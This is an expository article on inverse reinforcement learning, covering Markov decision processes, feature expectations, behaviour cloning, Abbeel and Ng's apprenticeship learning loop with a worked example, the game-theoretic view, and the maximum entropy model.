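# Inverse reinforcement learning as alternating policy learning and reward learning

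## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each action it can take there, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes uses of inverse reinforcement learning that include teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from a human pilot's flights and predicting taxi drivers' routes.

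Inferring a reward from behaviour is useful in practice because a good reward is often hard to write. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving. A driver weighs following distance against speed, keeps clear of the kerb and pedestrians, may slightly prefer the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither felt able to say how much weight each consideration should get. Engineers in that position usually adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, although showing someone how to drive is much easier.

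### Driving as a Markov decision process

Nearly all work in this field describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one after another under uncertainty. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator is a small example. The car moves faster than all the other traffic on a three-lane highway, at a fixed 25 metres per second, so the agent only decides where to steer.

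The *state* $s$ records the car's position across the road and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. Three of the five *actions* $a$ steer the car into one of the lanes, and the other two take it off the road on the left or the right. *Transition probabilities* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$. They depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means here. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ scores each step, for instance with a large negative number for a collision. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. The simulator runs at ten steps a second, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a collision ten seconds away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

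A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* is the discounted reward it earns on average,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and an optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds.

### Ways of summarising behaviour

To compare two drivers, an algorithm needs a summary of what each of them does. The most complete one in common use is the *occupancy measure*, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write as

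$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is how often, with discounting, the policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. The value of a policy is then a sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, $V(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Dividing $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ by its total over all actions in $s$ recovers the policy, so no two policies share an occupancy measure. A policy that matches an expert's occupancy measure exactly therefore has the same behaviour as the expert.

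*Feature expectations* are a coarser summary. A designer picks a list of features $\phi(s)$ that seem relevant to the task. Abbeel and Ng used fifteen, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car. The feature expectations of a policy are

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big],$$

the expected discounted total of each feature. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, then $V(\pi)=w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, and two policies with equal feature expectations earn equal reward whatever the weights are, even if they differ at every turn. For a polite driver in the simulator, with the totals rescaled so that the five road positions sum to one, the figures were 0.60 for the right lane, 0.20 for the middle, 0.13 for the left, 0.07 for the right-hand verge and zero for collisions.

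Real drivers also make mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues, who worked with recordings of people driving in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), describe such data as "inherently noisy and imperfect". A strictly optimal policy gives every inferior action a probability of zero, so one lapse by the driver would contradict the model altogether. A *soft-optimal policy* allows for lapses. It maximises reward plus entropy, where entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its choices:

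$$\pi_{\text{soft}} = \arg\max_\pi\; V(\pi) + H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}-\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Ho and Ermon write the same objective with a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed. A short derivation shows what such a policy looks like. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward for taking $a$ in $s$ plus the discounted value, entropy included, of everything that follows. In each state the policy must choose probabilities $p(a)$ that maximise $\sum_a p(a)\,[Q(s,a)-\log p(a)]$. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so $Q(s,a)-\log p(a)$ has the same value for every action. It follows that

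$$\pi_{\text{soft}}(a \mid s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}.$$

Better actions are more likely, but every available action has some chance of being chosen. An action one unit better than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and an action three units better is about 20 times as likely. The size of the rewards now matters, because larger rewards describe a driver who chooses the better action more reliably.

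### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to find a policy with the highest value, given the whole Markov decision process, including its reward. In the inverse problem, the reward is missing. The learner has the rest of the process, or at least a simulator of it, and *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of an *expert's* states and actions. Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward that best explains the demonstrations.

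The term "expert" is used loosely. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and one of the experts in their simulator was a driver who hit as many cars as possible. Which reward best explains the behaviour depends on how we assume the expert turns a reward into actions, for example by following an optimal or soft-optimal policy. Even with that assumption, many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. If the expert is optimal, a reward of zero everywhere is one of them.

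The problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour comes from control engineering. In a 1963 RAND Corporation memorandum, *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba took an optimal policy and the problem's constraints as given, asked which criteria would lead to that policy, and solved some simple cases. Accounts more often begin a year later with Rudolf Kalman, who asked when a given linear control law is optimal for some quadratic cost. Engineers call this problem inverse optimal control. Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning in 1998. Arora and Doshi report that he suggested using it to model human and animal behaviour, where nobody can simply write down the rewards.

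*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, presented the first algorithms under the new name. Ng and Russell characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and gave three methods for choosing among them. Two need the expert's entire policy. One of these stores a separate reward for every state, and the other builds the reward from features so that it can handle very large state spaces. The third needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories. All three select rewards that separate the expert's policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. Ng and Russell wanted to use them to acquire a skill from a demonstrator and to find out what reward a natural system is maximising.

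### Copying actions instead

Someone who only wants to reproduce the expert's skill can learn a policy from the demonstrations without inferring a reward. *Behaviour cloning* does this by supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label. It needs no simulator and no search for an optimal policy.

The best-known weakness of behavioural cloning is that errors compound, because the training examples all come from states the expert visited. A careful driver who stays in lane leaves no recordings of how to get back from the verge, so a cloned policy that drifts there has no examples to follow and is likely to err again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bound the added penalty when each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1 and the clone errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on the states the expert visits. Over $T$ steps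 there are $T$ chances of a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps, so the added penalty can reach $T^2\varepsilon$. For a two-minute drive of 1,200 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, mistakes with no after-effects would add 0.12 to the expected total penalty, while the compounding bound is 144.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) notes that the bound is tight, meaning that some tasks reach it. The paper's remedy, DAgger, runs the learner's policy, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the training set and fits the policy again. If the expert could recover quickly from any single wrong action, the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. DAgger needs the expert to be available throughout training. *Revisiting Open-Loop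 Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method.

Inverse reinforcement learning is another way to avoid compounding errors. Ho and Ermon argue that it does so because the learned cost ranks entire trajectories instead of fitting one decision at a time. Errors don't compound in the usual set-up, where the learner practises in the environment and receives a low reward when its mistakes lead to bad outcomes, but it is less clear that the reward itself is the reason. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied tasks such as steering, where actions vary smoothly. They proved that the errors of a smooth, deterministic learned policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. In their construction, the demonstrations fit two different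 systems, and any policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of them. The result also covers inverse reinforcement learning if the learner has no further contact with the environment, although knowing the transition probabilities would in principle avoid the problem. The protection therefore seems to come from practice in the environment or an accurate model of it, and the reward is useful because it gives the learner an objective for that practice.

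The case against cloning has also weakened since 2010. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the quadratic growth is partly a product of how researchers had trained and analysed the clones. Training with the logarithmic loss (the standard loss for predicting probabilities) makes the growth linear if the expert is deterministic and the learner uses one policy for all time steps that is flexible enough to represent the expert. If the total reward for the task also stays within a fixed range, the bound does not depend on the task's length. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between clone and expert did not widen as the task got longer. The walker has continuous actions, so the exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues proved is a worst case that does not occur for every robot. Simchowitz and colleagues also show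 that plain cloning works when the demonstrations spread widely enough over the states around the expert's path.

### Performing as well as the expert, and recovering its reward

Ng and Russell's two uses have different aims. The first is to produce a policy that performs as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, and the second is to learn that reward function. These aims are easy to confuse because the same algorithms are used for both.

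Abbeel and Ng achieve the first without the second. Suppose the true reward is $w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, with a weight vector of length at most one, and the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. Then

$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w^*\cdot\mu(\pi_E)| \le \|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \le \epsilon .$$

The learner performs within $\epsilon$ of the expert, but Abbeel and Ng state that their method need not recover the true reward weights $w^*$.

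The paper's driving results show that a learned policy can imitate a driver closely even when the learned reward weights are wrong about what the driver wanted. In one two-minute demonstration, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, crashing into those in the way. The learned policy also spent all its time in the middle lane, and its collision figure was 0.054 against the driver's 0.060. The middle lane has a weight of 0.81, as one would expect, but the weights are wrong in at least two places. The right lane has −0.51 and the left −0.28, although nothing in the driving style called for a preference between them, and collisions have a small positive weight, 0.009, although the driver was supposed to be indifferent to them.

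How to measure error also depends on the aim. Arora and Doshi point out that comparing the learned and true rewards number by number is a poor test, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change the optimal policy, while a difference at a few states can change behaviour considerably. They prefer to take the optimal policy for each reward and compare the two policies' values under the true reward. The difference in value is a sound measure of performance, but it can be zero even when the learned reward is wrong.

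Ho and Ermon ask why anyone with only the first aim should learn a cost function at all, if learning one takes a lot of computation and still does not specify how to act.

### The case for a reward

The usual reason for inferring a reward is that it describes a task better than a policy does. Abbeel and Ng call it a "presupposition" of the whole field that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

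The driving simulator illustrates the claim about succinctness, since its reward is fifteen weights, whereas a policy must specify an action for every combination of position and traffic. Abbeel and Ng also tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where the reward had 64 weights, one for each block of cells, and a policy had to cover 16,384 states. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the methods that copied actions needed. The test favoured their algorithm because the true reward was made of the same 64 blocks, an advantage that a learner with badly chosen features would not have had.

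Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument that a reward transfers to new environments better than a policy does. A small change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, with no straightforward way to repair it, but the reward still applies. For example, a driving policy copied from dry roads contains only the braking distances for those roads. A driver on an icy road still wants to avoid collisions and make good time, so a planner that has this reward can work out how early to brake on ice.

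This premise needs testing. Abbeel and Ng ran their learned policies in the same environments the demonstrations came from, so they did not test transfer. The argument also depends on the learner having found the expert's reward, rather than one that merely produces the right behaviour on the original road. The middle-lane driver's weights did no harm in the simulator, where the car could not change its speed. If the car could brake and were on a single-lane road, the lane weights would no longer distinguish one action from another. The small positive weight on collisions would then favour hitting the car in front, unless the weights on following distance outweighed it.

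## Alternating between a policy step and a reward step

Most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning start with a guess at the reward, then alternate between two steps. The *policy step*, or inner loop, trains a policy on the current reward. The *reward step*, or outer loop, revises the reward by comparing the learner's behaviour with the expert's. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), presents these two steps as the pattern that most methods share.

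Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm was the first standard form of this loop. Gammelli and colleagues still teach it, and *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) builds on it, with a policy step that only has to find a nearly optimal policy.

### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

The algorithm needs $k$ features, a simulator and $m$ demonstrations, and it assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features. It first averages the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations to get an estimate $\hat\mu_E$ of the expert's feature expectations.

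1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations $\mu^{(0)}$.
2. Reward step: among all weight vectors $w$ of length at most one, find the one that maximises the smallest of the gaps $w\cdot(\hat\mu_E-\mu^{(j)})$, where $j$ runs over every policy found so far. This smallest gap is the margin $t$.
3. If $t\le\epsilon$, stop.
4. Policy step: train a policy to maximise the reward $w\cdot\phi(s)$, using any reinforcement learning method.
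5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add them to the list and go back to the reward step.

Since $w\cdot\mu$ is the value of a policy under the reward $w\cdot\phi$, the margin is the amount by which the expert outscores the learner's best policy so far. The reward step finds the reward that maximizes this margin, and the policy step then trains a policy to score well under that reward. The loop stops when no reward gives a margin greater than $\epsilon$.

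Abbeel and Ng point out that the reward step is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier, with the expert as the only positive example and the learner's policies as the negative ones. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, calls the reward a classifier. It measures how much a behaviour resembles the expert's, and the policy step searches for behaviour that it will classify as the expert's.

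When the loop stops, it returns the whole list of policies. A person can look through them and choose one, as Abbeel and Ng did after 30 rounds in the driving simulator. Alternatively, one can use a *mixture*, which draws one policy from the list with fixed probabilities before each run and follows it to the end. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members', so mixtures can reach any point in the convex hull of the $\mu^{(j)}$ (the smallest convex region that contains them all). The margin $t$ is the distance from the expert's feature expectations to that region, so once $t\le\epsilon$, some mixture has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's.

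The inequality in the previous section implies that a policy that close to the expert performs within $\epsilon$ of it under every linear reward whose weight vector has length at most one. The distance $\|\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\|_2$ is the largest performance gap that any such reward can produce, and it occurs when $w$ has length one and points from $\mu(\pi)$ to $\mu_E$. If the true reward also has a part that the features don't capture, and that part is at most $\eta$ in size in every state, it changes each policy's value by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ and the gap by at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$.

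### The projection version, worked by hand

Abbeel and Ng's second version does away with the optimisation in the reward step. It keeps one point, $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and simply sets the weights to the remaining gap, $w=\hat\mu_E-\bar\mu$. When the policy step returns a policy with feature expectations $\mu$, the algorithm moves $\bar\mu$ along the line towards $\mu$ and stops at the point nearest the expert:

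$$\bar\mu \leftarrow \bar\mu+\alpha(\mu-\bar\mu),\qquad \alpha=\frac{(\mu-\bar\mu)\cdot(\hat\mu_E-\bar\mu)}{\|\mu-\bar\mu\|_2^2}.$$

Suppose a problem has two features and the learner has three policies, A with feature expectations (4, 0), B with (0, 3) and C with (0, 0). The expert's feature expectations are (2, 1). Starting from C, the gap to the expert is (2, 1), and the reward step uses this gap as the first weights. Under these weights A scores 2×4 + 1×0 = 8, B scores 3 and C scores 0, so the policy step returns A. The point nearest the expert on the line from C to A is (2, 0), an equal mixture of the two policies. The remaining gap, (0, 1), gives the next weights. B scores highest under them, and the next update moves $\alpha = 3/13$ of the way from the mixture to B.

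| Round | Current mixture | Distance to expert | Weights | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 2.24 | (2, 1) | A |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 1.00 | (0, 1) | B |
| 3 | (1.54, 0.69) | 0.55 | (0.46, 0.31) | A |
| 4 | (1.89, 0.59) | 0.42 | (0.11, 0.41) | B |

The distance falls in every round, but the weights do not settle. The first feature's weight is twice the second's, then zero, then one and a half times the second's, then less than a third of it. The weights also shrink towards zero, because they are the gap the algorithm is closing.

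The max-margin version solves the same problem sooner. Its first two rounds are identical to the projection version's, but once it has A, B and C, the expert lies inside their convex hull, which is a triangle. The margin is then zero, and a mixture of one half A, one third B and one sixth C matches the expert exactly. The projection version is slower because it never recomputes the whole mixture. It can reduce C's share only by adding more of A or B, and at the start of round 4 that share is still 0.33, about twice what it should be.

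Both versions take account of the earlier policies. If the reward step compared the expert with only the latest policy, the two steps could cycle forever, according to the Arbital post, and in the example they would. Comparing the expert with A alone gives a gap of (−2, 1), which makes B the best policy, and comparing the expert with B alone gives a gap of (2, −2), which makes A the best policy again.

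### Matching the expert without finding its reward

In this example, only the zero linear reward makes the expert optimal. If the expert is optimal under some weights $w$, none of A, B and C can score more than it does. The expert's feature expectations are one half of A's plus one third of B's plus one sixth of C's, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores. That average can be at least as high as each of the three scores only if they are all equal. C scores zero under any weights, so A and B must score zero too, which means that $4w_1=0$ and $3w_2=0$.

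The loop has therefore matched the expert's feature expectations without finding a reward that explains them. Under the first weights, (2, 1), the expert scores 5 and A scores 8. The max-margin version ends with weights of zero, because any other weights would give one of the three policies a higher score than the expert. Gammelli and colleagues mention that this trivial solution can occur when the expert is suboptimal.

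More generally, a non-zero linear reward always has its highest value on the edge of the set of feature expectations that the learner can reach, so an expert inside that set is not optimal for any such reward. A real expert can be inside the set because they make mistakes or care about something that the designer left out of the features. An expert on the edge is optimal for at least one non-zero linear reward, but the performance guarantee still does not depend on the loop finding that reward.

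The guarantee depends on the learner being able to match the expert. The Arbital post imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot. Collecting stars would then distinguish the human from the learner, so the reward step could assign it a high reward. A learner trained to pursue stars might finish with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human.

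### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after at most

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The reason is geometric. Let $d$ be the distance from the current mixture to the expert, and let $D$ be the largest possible distance between two policies' feature expectations, which is at most $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$ when each feature lies between 0 and 1. The best policy under the current weights scores at least as well as the expert, so its point lies on or beyond the plane that passes through the expert at right angles to $w$. The worst case is a point on that plane at distance $D$ from the expert. The mixture, the expert and the new policy then form a right-angled triangle with short sides $d$ and $D$, and the new distance $d'$ is the height of the triangle above its longest side:

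$$d'=\frac{dD}{\sqrt{d^2+D^2}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{d'^2}=\frac{1}{d^2}+\frac{1}{D^2}.$$

Every round increases $1/d^2$ by at least $1/D^2$, so after $n$ rounds the distance $d$ is at most $D/\sqrt n$. So $k/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$ rounds are enough, and the bound does not need the logarithm.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) removed the logarithm in a different way in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*. They noticed that the projection version is the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure for minimising a convex function over a convex set, applied to the squared distance from the expert. Frank–Wolfe suits the problem because it only has to maximise linear functions over the set, which here means solving ordinary reinforcement learning problems. Listing the corners of the set would be impractical because there can be too many policies. Abbeel and Ng's grid of 16,384 cells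 with four actions, for example, has $4^{16384}$ deterministic policies, a number with almost 10,000 digits.

The connection also suggested adding "away steps", which directly cut the share of a policy no longer needed in the mixture, such as C in the example. With away steps, the error shrinks exponentially at a rate that depends on the shape of the set, so the number of rounds grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. Zahavy and colleagues found that away steps reduced the error clearly faster in tests on a 5-by-5 grid and a driving simulator.

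A second theorem of Abbeel and Ng's covers the demonstrations. To perform within $\epsilon$ of the expert with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

of them. The proof asks how many samples would pin down the average of each feature separately, and then makes sure that all $k$ estimates are good at once. Neither theorem mentions the number of states. A larger world makes each policy step harder, but it does not call for more rounds or more demonstrations.

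Both bounds are very conservative. With the driving simulator's fifteen features, and totals rescaled by $1-\gamma$, even the bound without the logarithm requires 150,000 rounds to guarantee a distance of 0.01, whereas Abbeel and Ng ran 30. For the polite driver, the policy they picked came within 0.043 of the driver on each of the six features they reported. The policy for the driver who tried to hit other cars was a worse match. It spent 0.32 of its time in the middle lane against the driver's 0.47, and its collision figure was 0.133 against 0.117.

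The bound on demonstrations is just as loose for the 128-by-128 gridworld. It comes to about 100,000 demonstrations for 64 features, a rescaled error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, but a few were enough in practice. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction, and each of the 64 blocks had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward. Over 40 runs, the projection version converged slightly faster than the other version. The algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when the rewarded blocks were specified in advance.

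The gridworld experiment compared the loop with three crude methods of copying the expert's actions. One repeated the expert's action in any cell that appeared in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. The other two applied a single rule across each block of 256 cells, which was too coarse to represent the expert's policy however much data they had. The experiment is good evidence that the loop works when the features are right, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-designed method of copying actions.

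### A game between two players

The two steps pull the same quantity, $w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E$, in opposite directions. The policy step makes it as large as possible and the reward step makes it small. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated this as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A policy player chooses a mixture $\psi$, a reward player chooses weights $w$, and the policy player receives its lead over the expert. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference who commits first:

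$$\max_{\psi}\min_{w}\,\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big]=\min_{w}\max_{\psi}\,\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

The left side is the imitation problem, which is to find behaviour that performs well compared with the expert under the least favourable reward. The right side is the inverse reinforcement learning problem, which is to find a reward under which the best policy improves on the expert as little as possible.

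In Abbeel and Ng's setting, the weights can have either sign. The learner can never be sure of beating the expert, because the reward player can give a negative weight to any feature on which the learner exceeds the expert. Syed and Schapire instead required the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. The designer then has to define every feature so that more of it is better, but the learner may be able to beat the expert whatever the weights are.

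In the three-policy example, if both features are known to be good, a mixture of 4/7 A and 3/7 B has feature expectations of about (2.29, 1.29). It beats the expert by 2/7 on each feature and doesn't use C. The reward player's best weights are (3/7, 4/7), which make A and B equally good. This time the game ends with a non-zero reward, but the expert was not maximising it, because the expert scores 10/7 under it and the mixture scores 12/7.

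Syed and Schapire tested the idea in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions a second. The projection algorithm matched that collision rate, while their algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. Another expert drove slowly, aimed for other cars and often left the road. The projection algorithm copied this too, but their algorithm drove at medium speed, avoided other cars and stayed on the road. It behaved the same way without an expert, which suggests that the improvement came from the designer's knowledge of which features are good. If a driver wanted to hit other cars, their algorithm would fail to learn that goal. When a designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative, which makes the algorithm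 imitate the expert again.

Their reward step is a short calculation called multiplicative weights. All features start with equal weight. After each policy step, the algorithm multiplies the weight of feature $i$ by $\beta^{\mu_i-\mu_{E,i}}$, where $\beta$ is slightly less than one, and rescales the weights to sum to one. This shifts weight from features on which the learner is ahead of the expert to features on which it is behind. In the example, equal weights make A the best policy. A is ahead by 2 on the first feature and behind by 1 on the second, so weight moves to the second feature until B becomes the better choice.

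For a fixed accuracy and discount factor, the number of rounds Syed and Schapire's algorithm needs grows as $\ln k$, while Abbeel and Ng's bound grows as $k\ln k$, which is an extra factor of 64 when there are 64 features. Part of the reason is that Syed and Schapire measure error differently. When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the worst case is the learner's largest shortfall on any single feature, so small errors on many features do not add up as they do in Euclidean distance.

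### What no-regret updates guarantee

Multiplicative weights is a *no-regret* method. After $T$ rounds, the reward player's regret $R_T$ is the difference between the total it conceded and the total it would have conceded with the best single choice of weights in hindsight:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\cdot(\mu_t-\mu_E)-\min_{w}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w\cdot(\mu_t-\mu_E).$$

"No regret" means that the average, $R_T/T$, goes to zero however the other player behaves. Zahavy and colleagues give a short argument for why this is enough. Each policy $\pi_t$ is optimal for the weights $w_t$, so it scores at least as well as the expert under them, and every term in the first sum is zero or more. Dividing by $T$ and writing $\bar\mu$ for the average of the $\mu_t$ gives

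$$0\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\cdot(\mu_t-\mu_E)\;=\;\min_w\, w\cdot(\bar\mu-\mu_E)+\frac{R_T}{T}.$$

Therefore $w\cdot\bar\mu\ge w\cdot\mu_E-R_T/T$ for every permitted $w$, including the expert's true weights if those are permitted. With multiplicative weights, $R_T/T$ falls as $1/\sqrt T$, so halving the possible shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

If the policy step is only approximate, its errors add to the shortfall. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) states that, generally in zero-sum games of this kind, the distance of the two players' average strategies from equilibrium is the sum of their regrets divided by the number of rounds. This distance is measured by how much the players could still gain by switching strategies.

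The guarantee applies to $\bar\mu$, which belongs to a mixture of all $T$ policies, and it doesn't limit how bad the last policy can be. In the example, the policy step returns only A or B, however long the loop runs. Each is more than 2.2 away from the expert, and only their average gets close. At least one policy in the mixture must do as well as the mixture under the true reward, but nobody can tell which one without knowing that reward.

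Mixtures are awkward to use. Someone has to store every policy, and a car that drew its driving style at random each morning would match the expert only over many trips. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to replace any mixture with a single policy of the same value. If the mixture uses policy $\pi_j$ with probability $\lambda_j$, the single policy is

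$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_j\lambda_j\,\rho_{\pi_j}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_j\lambda_j\,\rho_{\pi_j}(s,a')}.$$

The formula averages the occupancy measures and then computes the policy from that average. Averaging the action probabilities directly would generally give the wrong answer, because a policy that hardly ever visits a state should have little influence on the actions chosen there. The method works because occupancy measures are defined by linear equations, in which the visits to a state equal the discounted arrivals plus the starts there. Any average of solutions to these equations is also a solution. However, computing an occupancy measure for every state and action is feasible only in fairly small problems.

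Such problems can be solved without the loop. Syed and colleagues wrote the game as one linear program, which searches over occupancy measures for the one with the largest guaranteed lead over the expert. On a 128-by-128 grid, the linear program took 80 seconds and the faster version of the loop took 308. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, the times were 11 and 1,402 seconds. The linear program did worse than the loop when the expert was far from optimal. In a driving test with a fast but careless expert and randomly chosen true weights, its policy scored 8.84 on average and the loop's scored 9.83, although both beat the expert's 8.25. The linear program also needs the exact transition probabilities and a variable for every state and action, so the loop remains the practical choice for a learner that has only a simulator.

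### Which player moves gradually

The game also applies to rewards that are not weighted sums of a few features. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) lets the reward player choose any function from a broad class and sorts existing algorithms by which player makes the gradual, no-regret updates. In a *dual* algorithm, such as Abbeel and Ng's loop, the reward changes gradually and the policy player replies each time with a fully trained policy. In a *primal* algorithm, such as Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, the policy changes gradually and the reward player replies with the most damaging reward it can find.

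For both kinds, if no reward in the class separates the learner from the expert by more than $\epsilon$ per step on average, the learner's total shortfall over $T$ steps is at most $2\epsilon T$. For algorithms that compare actions only in the states the expert visited, such as behavioural cloning, the corresponding bound grows as $T^2$, because errors compound. When the learner runs in the environment, its trajectories include every bad step that follows a mistake, so the reward step can penalise them all.

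Swamy and colleagues also note that the policy in a plain dual algorithm tends to shift rapidly as the reward changes, as it does between A and B. Adding an entropy bonus to the policy player's objective makes the policy change smoothly, and a single soft-optimal policy can then come close to equilibrium without averaging.

Recent theory mostly studies this version of the game. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses it for linear rewards, assuming that different weights always lead to different behaviour. The paper compares the expert's and learner's trajectories using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With $n$ demonstrations, the gap between this divergence and the lowest value the chosen features allow shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, whereas earlier guarantees improved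 only as $1/\sqrt n$. The result holds even if the expert is not soft-optimal for any reward in the class. The learner then approaches the closest imitation that the features can express.

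## Choosing a reward by maximum entropy, likelihood or classification

Abbeel and Ng's loop can match an expert's feature expectations without identifying a specific reward, and different mixtures of policies can match them equally well. Later methods changed the reward step so that it selects a specific reward. They assume a probabilistic model of how behaviour depends on the reward, then search for the reward that best fits the demonstrations under that model.

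### Maximum entropy over trajectories

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced the best-known model of this kind in 2008. Suppose that every action has a certain outcome, so that a trajectory $\tau$ depends only on the agent's choices, and write $\phi(\tau)$ for its discounted feature totals. The learner needs a probability $p(\tau)$ for each trajectory such that its feature expectations match the expert's:

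$$\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)=\hat\mu_E .$$

Usually many sets of probabilities meet this condition. The paper picks the one with the highest entropy, on the grounds that any other would favour some trajectories without a basis in the features. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a more formal justification. If an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those that meet the condition, the maximum entropy distribution has the lowest expected logarithmic loss.

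To find the maximum, we add each constraint to the objective with a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. With multipliers $w$ for the features and $\lambda$ for the requirement that probabilities sum to one, the objective is

$$-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)+w\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)\phi(\tau)-\hat\mu_E\Big)+\lambda\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)-1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log p(\tau)-1+w\cdot\phi(\tau)+\lambda=0$, and therefore

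$$p(\tau)=\frac{\exp(w\cdot\phi(\tau))}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}\exp(w\cdot\phi(\tau')).$$

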